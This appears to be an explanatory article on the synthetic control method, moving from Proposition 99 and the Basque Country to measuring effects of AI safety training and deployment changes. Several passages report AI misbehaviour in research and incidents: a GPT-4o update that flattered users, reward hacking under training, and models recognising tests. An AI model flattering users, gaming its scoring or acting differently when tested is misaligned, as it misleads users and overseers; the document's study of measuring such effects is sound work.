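# The synthetic control method and its use in evaluating AI training and deployment changes

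## What synthetic control does and the problem it solves

The synthetic control method is a statistical technique for estimating the effect of a single event on a single unit, such as a law on a state or a terrorist campaign on a region. The researcher takes a set of units the event did not affect, finds the weighted average of them that best matched the affected unit before the event, and uses that average to estimate what would have happened without the event. The difference between the affected unit and this average after the event is the estimated effect. Researchers have used the method thousands of times since 2003, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), on questions that include gun laws, minimum wages and immigration. The economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens called it "arguably the most important innovation in the policy evaluation literature" of the previous 15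 years. Abadie, one of the method's inventors, quotes that verdict in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) but warns that perfunctory applications can produce misleading estimates.

California's Proposition 99 illustrates the problem that synthetic control addresses. Voters passed the law in November 1988. From January 1989, it added 25 cents to the state's tax on a pack of cigarettes and paid for anti-smoking education and media campaigns. A wave of local clean-air ordinances followed. By 1999, cigarette consumption per head in California had more than halved. The problem is to estimate how much of that decline the law caused.

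### The missing counterfactual

To answer, we would also need to know cigarette sales per head in a California where Proposition 99 had failed. Statisticians call this the counterfactual, the outcome the treated unit would have had without the event. We can observe a unit with the treatment or without it, but never both, so we can never observe the effect itself. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

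Better measurement doesn't solve this problem. The California sales figures come from tax receipts on packs sold in the state, so they have almost no sampling error, but the counterfactual is as unknown as it would be with a rough survey.

Holland's way out is to change the question. Write $Y^I$ for a unit's outcome with the intervention and $Y^N$ for its outcome with no intervention. The effect on one unit, $Y^I - Y^N$, is out of reach, but the average effect over a population is

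$$E[Y^I - Y^N] = E[Y^I] - E[Y^N],$$

and different units can supply the two terms on the right. Some get the treatment and inform the first average; the rest go without and inform the second. The catch is that units which end up with the treatment often differ from those which don't. Patients who choose a new drug may be sicker to begin with. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the toss has nothing to do with how sick anyone is, or with anything else about them, measured or not. With a thousand patients on each side the leftover differences mostly cancel, and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a good estimate of the average effect.

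Holland says that this cancelling requires a large population rather than one or two units. Suppose a coin toss in 1988 had decided whether California or Texas would get the tobacco programme. The toss would have been fair but nearly useless, because Texas differs from California in many ways and there would be no other pairs of states over which those differences could average out. In reality, Californians voted for the law, perhaps because they were already turning against smoking. Holland adds that an average effect may describe any particular unit badly if effects vary a lot between units, which matters for Proposition 99 because the question is how it affected California in particular.

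### Two simpler comparisons

The simplest substitute for the counterfactual is the unit's own past. A before-and-after comparison uses the outcome just before the event to estimate what would have happened without it. The main assumption, which Holland calls temporal stability, is that the untreated outcome doesn't depend on when one measures it. This is reasonable for a light switch. If a lamp was dark a second before someone flipped the switch and lit a second after, the switch turned it on, unless the lamp was already flickering on its own.

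California's cigarette sales were already falling before Proposition 99, from 120.2 packs per head in 1980 to 90.1 in 1988. A comparison of 1988 with 1996 would therefore credit the law with whatever part of that decline would have continued anyway. Some early studies of the law tried to correct for this by extending the old trend in a straight line, but this replaces the assumption that sales would have stayed level with the assumption that they would have kept changing at the same rate. California's sales had risen until the late 1970s, so a line drawn through the earlier years would have wrongly predicted rising sales. In Abadie's view, comparing a single unit over time works well for large effects that appear quickly. Over several years, other shocks to the outcome accumulate and cannot be separated from the effect of the event.

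The usual next step is to bring in a comparison group. Difference-in-differences takes the treated unit's change over time and subtracts the comparison group's change over the same time:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{DiD}} = (Y_{1,\text{after}} - Y_{1,\text{before}}) - (Y_{c,\text{after}} - Y_{c,\text{before}}),$$

where unit 1 is the treated unit and $c$ is the comparison group. In a famous study the economists David Card and Alan Krueger looked at fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992. Between February and November, employment per restaurant went from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time equivalents in New Jersey, and from 23.33 to 21.17 in neighbouring Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had not changed. The estimate is 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 extra jobs per restaurant. Most of that comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result leans heavily on the idea that New Jersey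 would have had the same fall.

The parallel trends assumption is that, without the event, the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) describes it as the fundamental assumption of difference-in-differences, and one that very often fails.

It fails for California, and the failure is visible before the law existed. In 2010 Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, compared California with the population-weighted average of 38 states that had no large tobacco programme of their own:

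| Packs sold per head | 1975 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 127.1 | 120.2 | 90.1 |
| Average of 38 control states | 132.8 | 136.6 | 114.2 |
| Gap | 5.7 | 16.4 | 24.1 |

Difference-in-differences can show a large effect even before the law was passed. Comparing 1980 with 1988 gives an estimate of (90.1 − 120.2) − (114.2 − 136.6) = −7.7 packs, and starting from 1975 instead gives −18.4.

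For the real law, California's shortfall against the national average grew from 22.5 packs before 1988 to 40.4 packs ten years later, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 17.9 packs. This estimate is hard to interpret because some of it may be the old drift continuing, which would make it too big, while the national average also includes states such as Massachusetts that passed similar laws in the 1990s, which would make it too small.

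Abadie and colleagues explain that the subtraction goes wrong when the influence of hidden differences between states changes over time. If that influence stays constant, difference-in-differences cancels it out. Suppose, to invent an example, that Californians were always somewhat more health-conscious than other Americans. If that trait had little effect on smoking in 1970 but a considerable effect by 1988, the estimate would still include the increase in its effect after subtracting the earlier year from the later one.

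### From the Basque Country to California

The method began with a case in which both of the simpler comparisons were unreliable. In *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) set out to estimate what terrorism by the separatist group ETA had cost the Basque Country. ETA killed almost 800 people over some thirty years, and in that time the region fell from third to sixth of Spain's 17 regions in GDP per head. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of terrorism with that of a slump that hit all of Spain from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, when the killing was at its worst. A comparison with the rest of Spain would also have been unreliable, because there was little reason to expect the two economies to grow in parallel. In the 1960s, the Basque Country had a GDP per head of about \$5,285 (in 1986 dollars), against \$3,633 for Spain as a whole, and industry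 made up 45% of its output, against 27% nationally.

So they built a comparison region by combining other regions. From the 16 available, their procedure produced a mixture of about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid, which had a GDP per head of \$5,271 in the 1960s. This "synthetic" Basque Country and the real one behaved similarly until 1975, when ETA's campaign became large-scale. The real one then fell behind, by about 10% overall across the 1980s and 1990s and by as much as 12% at times. The match was weaker on industry, which made up only 38% of the synthetic region's output because no other region was as industrial as the Basque Country. A more industrial economy might have done worse in that slump even in peacetime.

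Abadie and colleagues then turned the idea into a general method. They set out a statistical model under which it works and added a test that repeats the analysis on units that had no intervention, to see whether the real estimate is unusually large by comparison. They applied the method to Proposition 99 and estimated that the programme lowered cigarette sales by an average of almost 20 packs per head a year over 1989–2000, or roughly 25%. This implies that Californians bought about 60 packs a year each instead of about 80. The estimated effect grew over time and reached about 26 packs by 2000.

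An earlier regression study by Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz estimated the reduction at about 14 packs by 1997, while the synthetic control estimate for that year is 24. Both studies describe the same fall in California's sales. Abadie and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier study's comparison group, which was the rest of the country, including the states that had copied California. Because the choice of comparison group can change the estimate substantially, much of the work in a synthetic control study goes into constructing the counterfactual.

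### Notation

There are $J+1$ units. Unit 1 is the treated unit, and units 2 to $J+1$ form the donor pool, the unaffected units (donors) available for building the comparison. Time runs over periods $t = 1, \dots, T$, and the first $T_0$ periods come before the event. $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome of unit $j$ in period $t$.

For the treated unit after the event, the observed outcome $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome with the intervention, and the counterfactual is $Y^N_{1t}$. The effect in period $t$ is

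$$\tau_{1t} = Y_{1t} - Y^N_{1t}, \qquad t > T_0.$$

Only the second term is unknown, so estimating the effect comes down to estimating the counterfactual. Synthetic control does this with a weighted average of the donors, whose weights $w_j$ are zero or more and sum to one:

$$\hat Y^N_{1t} = \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad \hat\tau_{1t} = Y_{1t} - \hat Y^N_{1t}.$$

The hats mark estimates. For Proposition 99, $J = 38$ and $T_0 = 19$, and the data cover 1970 to 2000, so $T = 31$. The estimate $\hat\tau_{1t}$ for 2000 is about −26 packs. The effect has a subscript $t$ because it can differ from year to year, as it did in California. The notation also rests on the assumptions that the event changed nothing before period $T_0 + 1$ and never changed the donors.

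### The same question about an AI model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are built in stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists these as sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integration into a system. In pretraining, the developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and other data to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training shapes how the model behaves, through further training on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Before release, it runs safety evaluations, which test, for example, how often the model helps with harmful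 requests. Finally, it puts the model into a product with filters and rules about who may use it for what. A training intervention is a change in how the model is trained, such as a new safety training method. A deployment policy is a rule about how the finished model is offered or used.

Developers already compare each release with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on a broad measure of misaligned behaviour, and better than Mythos 5. This before-and-after comparison is useful for describing the models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of any one change in training, because successive releases can differ in their data, computing power and many details of post-training all at once. Deployment can also change while the model stays the same. For example, Fable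 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards.

Suppose a developer adopts a new safety training method and its next model helps with fewer harmful requests. Other developers' models may have improved over the same months, much as smoking was falling in other states. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody is going to build a hundred of them and assign the method at random. A weighted average of other developers' models might show what the new model would have been like without the method. Similarly, a weighted average of other regions might show what would have happened without a new product rule. No one seems to have published such a study of a safety training method.

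## State the effect and check whether an experiment is possible

Synthetic control is a fallback for when a good experiment isn't possible. AI developers can often run an experiment, because they can train a model with and without a change or randomly assign users to versions. So before building a synthetic control, a researcher should state exactly which effect they want to estimate and check whether an experiment could measure it.

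### Which effect?

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a precise definition. They use the term training recipe, written $\psi$, for everything a developer controls in training, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment $a$ is a change to the recipe, and $y$ is an outcome such as a benchmark score. The effect of the treatment is

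$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = E[y(a) \mid \psi] - E[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

where $y(\emptyset)$ is the outcome under the unchanged recipe. These are the $Y^I$ and $Y^N$ of the previous section, averaged because two runs of one recipe can differ. The effect depends on $\psi$, so "the effect of the safety method" is ambiguous until we know which recipe the developer added it to.

Take an invented release that brings in a new safety training method along with new data, a larger model and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Suppose we could build all four combinations and measure how often each model helps with harmful requests:

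| | Old safety training | New safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, size and system prompt | 12% | 6% |
| New data, size and system prompt | 8% | 5% |

The rate falls from 12% to 5% between releases, a drop of 7 points. Adding the new method to the old recipe cuts the rate by 6 points, but adding it to the new recipe cuts the rate by only 3. The other changes alone cut it by 4 points. The 6-point and 4-point cuts add up to more than 7 because the method and the other changes partly fix the same failures. Someone could call the 7, the 6 or the 3 "the effect of the new safety training", and outsiders see only the 12% and 5% rates.

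A synthetic control made from other developers' models would not separate these. At best, it removes the progress the donors shared and leaves the combined effect of everything else the release changed.

Real changes interact too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power various design improvements saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Interactions can also do harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused this together, by weakening the main reward signal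 that had limited sycophancy.

The size of an effect also depends on what the change is compared with. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a way to limit the damage from harmful examples in post-training data. They first trained a model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special context, marked by an invented word. Then they trained it on risky medical, financial and sports advice labelled with that word, and tested it without the label. The method cut misaligned behaviour beyond the advice questions by about 20 percentage points compared with no such preparation. But preparation on more innocent material, such as documents in which the special context makes the AI relate everything to baking, cut it by about 13 points, so the content about misbehaviour may account for only about a third of the reduction. The method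 also did no better than the simpler alternative of telling the model, during the harmful training, that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice.

The outcome needs to be stated just as precisely. When O'Brien and colleagues told the finished model in the test's system prompt that it was in "quarantine mode", its rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51%.

The period matters because a product can change while the model's weights stay fixed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes that Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. One, a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, lasted only from 16 to 20 April. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and Anthropic writes that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. None of them affected the API,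 which programmers use to access the model directly, so a study of API responses would have found no decline.

For the invented release, the 3-point cut is the effect of replacing the old safety training with the new method while keeping the rest of the new recipe unchanged. A usable statement of this effect would also specify the outcome, which is the share of 500 fixed harmful requests that the model helps with in the release's first week, under the release's own system prompt.

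### Experiments a developer can run

The most direct experiment is an ablation, which trains models with and without one component. Nothing else differs systematically between them, so hidden differences between developers or dates can't explain the result.

When the change comes late in training, a developer may be able to run an experiment even on a very large model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise safety training methods for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. In one test, training an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples brought its scores on those problems close to the released model's. Training on so few examples takes little enough compute that a developer can repeat it many times.

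Pretraining changes are much more expensive to test, so developers try them on smaller models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing changes on a "ladder" of model sizes. The developer accepts a change only if it reliably saves computing power across the sizes without hurting stability or other evaluations. In the developer's experience, an apparent saving or loss has to exceed 5% to stand out from random noise.

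Much of that noise comes from the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of one billion parameters three times on each of 25 datasets and found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 percentage points of accuracy. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and each version gets $n$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

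$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$, one run of each version gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and three runs of each give 1.6. A real 3-point effect would be hard to distinguish from noise with one run of each and borderline with three.

Reinforcement learning can be even noisier. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes on a measure of faithful reasoning, using three seeds each. The first scheme scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The first scheme did better on the third seed but much worse on the second, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have picked either scheme. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one training method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 27.7% on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6%, and reward hacking increased in roughly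 a fifth of runs.

Large effects can be consistent across training seeds even when small ones are not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the main gains of a pretraining method kept their sign in all three seeds at three billion parameters, while a small effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

The usual error bar on a benchmark score leaves out this variation between training runs, because it covers only the choice of questions. For the 1,000-question benchmark in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. A developer with a single run can still get a rough idea of the noise from how much the score varies across the run's last checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models that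 differed only in starting weights or data order, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also varied more across the last checkpoints of one run. Full repeat runs give a better estimate, and they can also serve as placebos later.

For a deployment change, the developer can randomise users, and there are enough of them for Holland's argument to work. But the developer still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI gave its GPT-4o update to a small number of users before release and tracked signals such as thumbs-up ratings. The users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it overruled the expert testers who felt something was slightly off.

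### When there is no experiment to run

At the largest scale, pretraining is so expensive that a developer may be able to train a model only once, as König and colleagues note. In that case, the developer can't do a second run that leaves out the new component.

The change may also have reached everyone already, leaving no untreated users. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on the 28th. Anyone who still has the old version can run both on the same prompts, but that comparison doesn't measure how people would have behaved with the old one. A slower, region-by-region rollout leaves a comparison group until it reaches the last region.

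Outsiders have fewer options still, because they can't retrain a proprietary model and often don't know how it was built. Developers routinely keep even parameter counts secret, and many that publish their weights don't describe their pretraining data. An outsider can run an ablation on an open model, but that measures the effect of the change under a different training recipe.

Finally, the behaviour may not exist in models small enough to experiment on. If only very large models can carry out some form of deception, an ablation on small models cannot show a reduction in it.

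### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the possible failures into four kinds, which they adapt from the social sciences. The table applies them to a small-scale ablation and to a comparison of released models.

| Validity | Question | Small-scale ablation | Comparison of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable despite limited, noisy data? | Yes, with enough runs | Often doubtful, with few large models |
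| Internal | Did the treatment cause the difference? | Yes, if nothing else differs | Main weakness |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | Main weakness | Doubtful if the estimate averages over developers |
| Construct | Do the measured treatment and outcome match the question? | Usually | Usually |

Their main example of an internal failure is calendar time. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but a comparison by date mixes the effect of newer architectures with that of training data, which developers have increasingly chosen to resemble the benchmarks. Publication is another source of bias. Some developers privately test many variants of a model and publish the best score, which makes their training choices look better than they are.

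Construct validity fails when a researcher replaces the treatment or outcome of interest with one that is easier to test. To study how much private text a model leaks, researchers often fine-tune it on that text several times, but they want to know about text it saw once in pretraining. Models tend to forget text they saw only once early in training, so these experiments overstate the leakage. Estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions replaces the outcome, and these estimates are unreliable for the best models, which are often the ones researchers want to evaluate.

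The paper also covers studies that compare treated and untreated units within a single training run, such as documents the model trained on and documents it didn't. This avoids differences between developers. But training on one document changes the weights the model uses to process all the others, so the treatment can also affect the comparison group, a problem called interference.

Synthetic control belongs with the comparisons of released models. It estimates the effect on one developer, so it avoids the averaging in the table's third row. Its main weakness is still confounding.

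### A small clean experiment or a full-scale comparison

Evaluators often have to choose between a small ablation whose result may not transfer to full scale and a full-scale comparison that may be confounded. The ablation is more trustworthy the better results from small models predict results from large ones.

Small training runs predict fairly well which of two datasets will produce a better model at a moderately larger size. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes. When they ranked datasets by the results at 150 million parameters, they picked the better of two datasets for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. They therefore chose wrongly about one time in five over a sevenfold increase in size, and the increase to a leading model is far larger.

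Small models are also sensitive to how they are trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could reverse the ranking of two datasets. They addressed this by training the small models at a very low learning rate, which raised the rank correlation with carefully tuned one-billion-parameter models above 0.95 across 23 datasets.

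Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are also fairly optimistic, but only for researchers who tune thoroughly. They could not recover a reliable relation between model size and performance with 16 training configurations per size, but could with 256. Even then, small sampling errors grew large when they extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Their approach also requires the training data to stay the same. Because many safety methods change the data, much of this optimism doesn't apply to them.

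Even an effect that keeps its sign can change in size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new training algorithms were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage in computing power grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

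The evidence on safety training is mixed. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found on small models kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a pretraining method that lowered the success rate of attacks at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' method worked at 120 billion parameters, the only size they had tuned it for, but it worked inconsistently at 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. The cause may be the tuning more than the scale, but a developer who can't afford to retune at full size would still face the problem.

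Now return to the invented release, where the new method's true effect on the new recipe is a 3-point cut. Suppose that a small-scale ablation on the old recipe finds a cut of 6 points. Suppose also that other developers' models improved by 2 points over the same months, so that a synthetic control attributes 5 of the release's 7 points to what this developer changed. Roughly,

$$\text{ablation} = \text{true effect} + \text{transfer error},$$

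$$\text{synthetic control} = \text{true effect} + \text{rest of the bundle} + \text{confounding}.$$

Both estimates, 6 and 5, are far too large, for unrelated reasons, so their similarity is not evidence that either is right. Running more seeds would narrow the ablation's margin of error around 6 but would not bring the estimate closer to 3.

Repeating the ablation with the new data and at two or three model sizes would help more. If the reduction shrinks from 6 points to 4 across these runs, the developer knows not to expect 6 at full scale. If it holds steady, and small models show the behaviour at all, the ablation is probably a better guide than the full-scale comparison. The full-scale comparison is most useful when the effect changes with model size or appears only in the largest models, and it may be the only evidence available to outsiders. It is easiest to interpret when the release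 changed little besides the safety method.

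## Arrange AI models into units, periods and outcomes

Synthetic control needs the same units measured period after period. California had a cigarette sales figure for every year from 1970 to 2000 and remained the same state throughout. A released AI model has no such series, because its weights stay fixed and the next release is a different model. So the researcher has to find something that persists through the event and has scores on both sides of it. There are at least five ways to do this:

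| Unit | Period | History before the event | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Quarter | Scores of its earlier main models | Other developers |
| Deployed service | Day | Daily measurements before the change | The service in other regions, or other services |
| Training run | Checkpoint | Checkpoints saved before the change | Sibling runs |
| Behaviour | Release | That behaviour's scores in the developer's earlier models | Behaviours the change did not target |
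| Training example | Checkpoint | How well the model predicted the example before training on it | Examples outside the training data |

### Developers and services

An outsider studying a new safety training method would probably use developers as units and score each one's newest main model every quarter. They would need to define "main" in advance, for example as the most capable model on general sale, because developers often sell several sizes at once, and switching from a large model to a small one could look like an effect of the method.

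AI developers have short release histories, so a weighted average of other developers' scores can match the treated developer's scores by luck. For example, a developer that releases a main model every six months would have 16 quarterly scores over four years but only eight different models, because every other quarter repeats the previous score. The repeats make the series look longer without adding information.

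A deployed service has a much longer history, since its operator can measure it every day. Regions can then be the units, as in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), which used synthetic controls built from countries. But if the model stays the same for 90 days, the 90 daily measurements mostly reflect changes in its users and give little evidence of how the service would respond to an upgrade.

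Outsiders can also run a fixed test on a service every day, but they have to run it through the same product that users have, as the Claude Code case showed.

### Training runs

A single training run can supply dozens of periods, one for each checkpoint. The event might be a change to the training data halfway through, and the donors would be sibling runs without that change. If one sibling is otherwise identical to the treated run, comparing the two is already an ablation. Synthetic control becomes useful when every available sibling differs from the treated run in some other way.

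Sibling runs that branch from one shared checkpoint have exactly the same history up to that point. Every weighted average of them therefore fits that history perfectly, so the history can't be used to choose the weights. Runs that split some time before the event are more informative.

OLMo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints, illustrates the problem. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve of its seven-billion-parameter checkpoints on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. One training branch led to an ordinary assistant, called Instruct, and another to Think, which reasons at length before it answers. Both started from the same base model. They then went through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), direct preference optimisation, or DPO (learning from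 pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning. An AI grader judged what share of final answers gave substantive harmful help:

| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
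| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Think's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench is 3.7 points higher than Instruct's. Latif and colleagues warn against using Instruct as a control to attribute this gap to reasoning training, because the branches also differ in their data and training objectives. Synthetic control couldn't separate these causes either, since the only shared history in the table is one base model. The large fall in unsafe answers after the base model may also come partly from the test, because the base model received each request as raw text, while the later checkpoints received it in a chat format.

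Other OLMo 3 siblings diverge even more. Five variants were trained with reinforcement learning, each on a different objective, without the earlier post-training stages. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Two runs with the same starting point can therefore be poor substitutes for each other.

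Scores also fluctuate between the checkpoints of a single run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports one comparison with a gain of 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average difference over six checkpoints was −0.28, and only two of the six showed a gain. A study that uses checkpoints as periods should therefore average scores over several neighbouring checkpoints.

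### Behaviours

A developer's own models could also supply the donors. Suppose a new method targets help with cyberattacks, and the developer has also tested every release for flattery and made-up citations. Each behaviour is a unit, and its scores in earlier releases are its history. If general progress affects all of these behaviours, a weighted average of the untargeted ones might show how the targeted one would have changed without the new method.

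This arrangement is weak because behaviours don't have to change together. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured two skills at four stages of OLMo 3's post-training. The scores for telling sound descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones were 0.44, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61. The corresponding scores for fabricated statistics stayed near zero, at 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, so neither skill would have been much use for predicting the other.

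Safety training that makes a model more cautious in general would also lower the rates of the donor behaviours, so the synthetic control would understate the training's effect. This arrangement probably suits narrow methods best, and only if the behaviours moved together over many earlier releases.

### Training examples

Researchers have used panel methods, which follow many units over time, inside a single training run. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much training on a piece of text improves a model's ability to predict that text. The counterfactual is how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

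Their method is difference-in-differences. The treated units are texts that the model trains on at step $g$, and the comparison group is a set of held-out texts, marked $\infty$. The outcome $Y_c$ at checkpoint $c$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. With bars for group averages, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right).$$

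Suppose, hypothetically, that the treated texts' average rises from −2.90 to −2.70 per word while the held-out texts' average rises from −2.95 to −2.90. The held-out texts' rise of 0.05 reflects general improvement at predicting text, which the model would have made anyway, so the estimated memorisation is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The estimate assumes that without training on the treated texts, the model would have improved by the same amount on both groups (parallel trends), and that a text has no effect before the model trains on it (no anticipation). Parallel trends is far more believable here than it was for California, where residents chose their tobacco law. Developers shuffle their training data, so the texts at step 20,000 are close to a random sample of the whole dataset. The held-out texts can be harder or easier on average, as long as the model would otherwise improve on both groups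 at the same rate.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a set of eight open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest had no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect of a text was strongest early in training, when the learning rate was high, but the memorisation of many early texts did not last. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. The pattern across training in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion one well.

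The study covers one family of English-language models, and its estimates are averages over groups of texts. It didn't need synthetic control because it had thousands of units and nearly random timing, both of which are missing when a single developer adopts a safety method.

Repeated texts are a problem for this design because an early copy can affect the model before the recorded treatment date. The researchers used a deduplicated version of the dataset to limit this. Later work on Pythia suggests the precaution was sensible. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that frequently repeated texts which the one-billion-parameter model eventually memorised had diverged from comparison texts by step 256 of 143,000. They chose the texts by whether the final model had memorised them, so the gap describes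 how memorisation develops and doesn't estimate the effect of training on a text.

Other researchers have replaced the natural shuffling with deliberate randomisation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, randomly assigned passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. They also varied when the texts appeared, and found that models can forget sensitive text if it stops appearing in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside one training run by changing 1.8% of its data, and found negligible interactions between them. This approach lets researchers study small, separate changes to the data without a training run for each. It would be less suitable for a safety method meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

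Researchers have also applied econometric designs other than panels to AI models. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses a regression discontinuity to compare word fragments that narrowly made it into a model's vocabulary with ones that narrowly missed.

### Keep the test the same

Whatever the units are, their scores have to be comparable across periods. The safest approach is to keep copies of the old models and run them all with the same test, grader and settings. Using scores from launch announcements would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

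Changing the grader can change which model looks safer. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues' main grader judged 4.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers unsafe, against 5.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The benchmark's own grader reversed the order, with rates of 18.2% and 13.1%. The scoring instructions matter too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had an AI grader look for signs that models had recognised a test. On a scale of 0 to 3, roughly 3% to 6% of outputs from post-trained OLMo 3 models scored above zero. When the grader rescored the same outputs from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero.

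If the training method uses an AI grader to reward the model, the study needs a different grader to measure the outcome, because the model may have learned the first grader's quirks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses two graders and tests each model with the one not used to train it.

A model's settings can affect its results as much as its training. In Latif and colleagues' tests, turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised its unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8%, with the weights unchanged. A study also needs a rule for missing answers. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests. Its unsafe rate was 18.3% of the answers it gave, or 11.7% of all requests if a missing answer counts as safe. A model that runs out of space before answering hasn't refused, so a study should report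 the share of missing answers separately and check whether it changes at the event.

Repeat runs can give different results even when their recorded settings are identical. Latif and colleagues twice compared a safety-trained model with its starting point, taking one answer per request. The trained model was 3.0 points worse the first time and 5.5 points better the second. They switched to eight answers per request for their main results.

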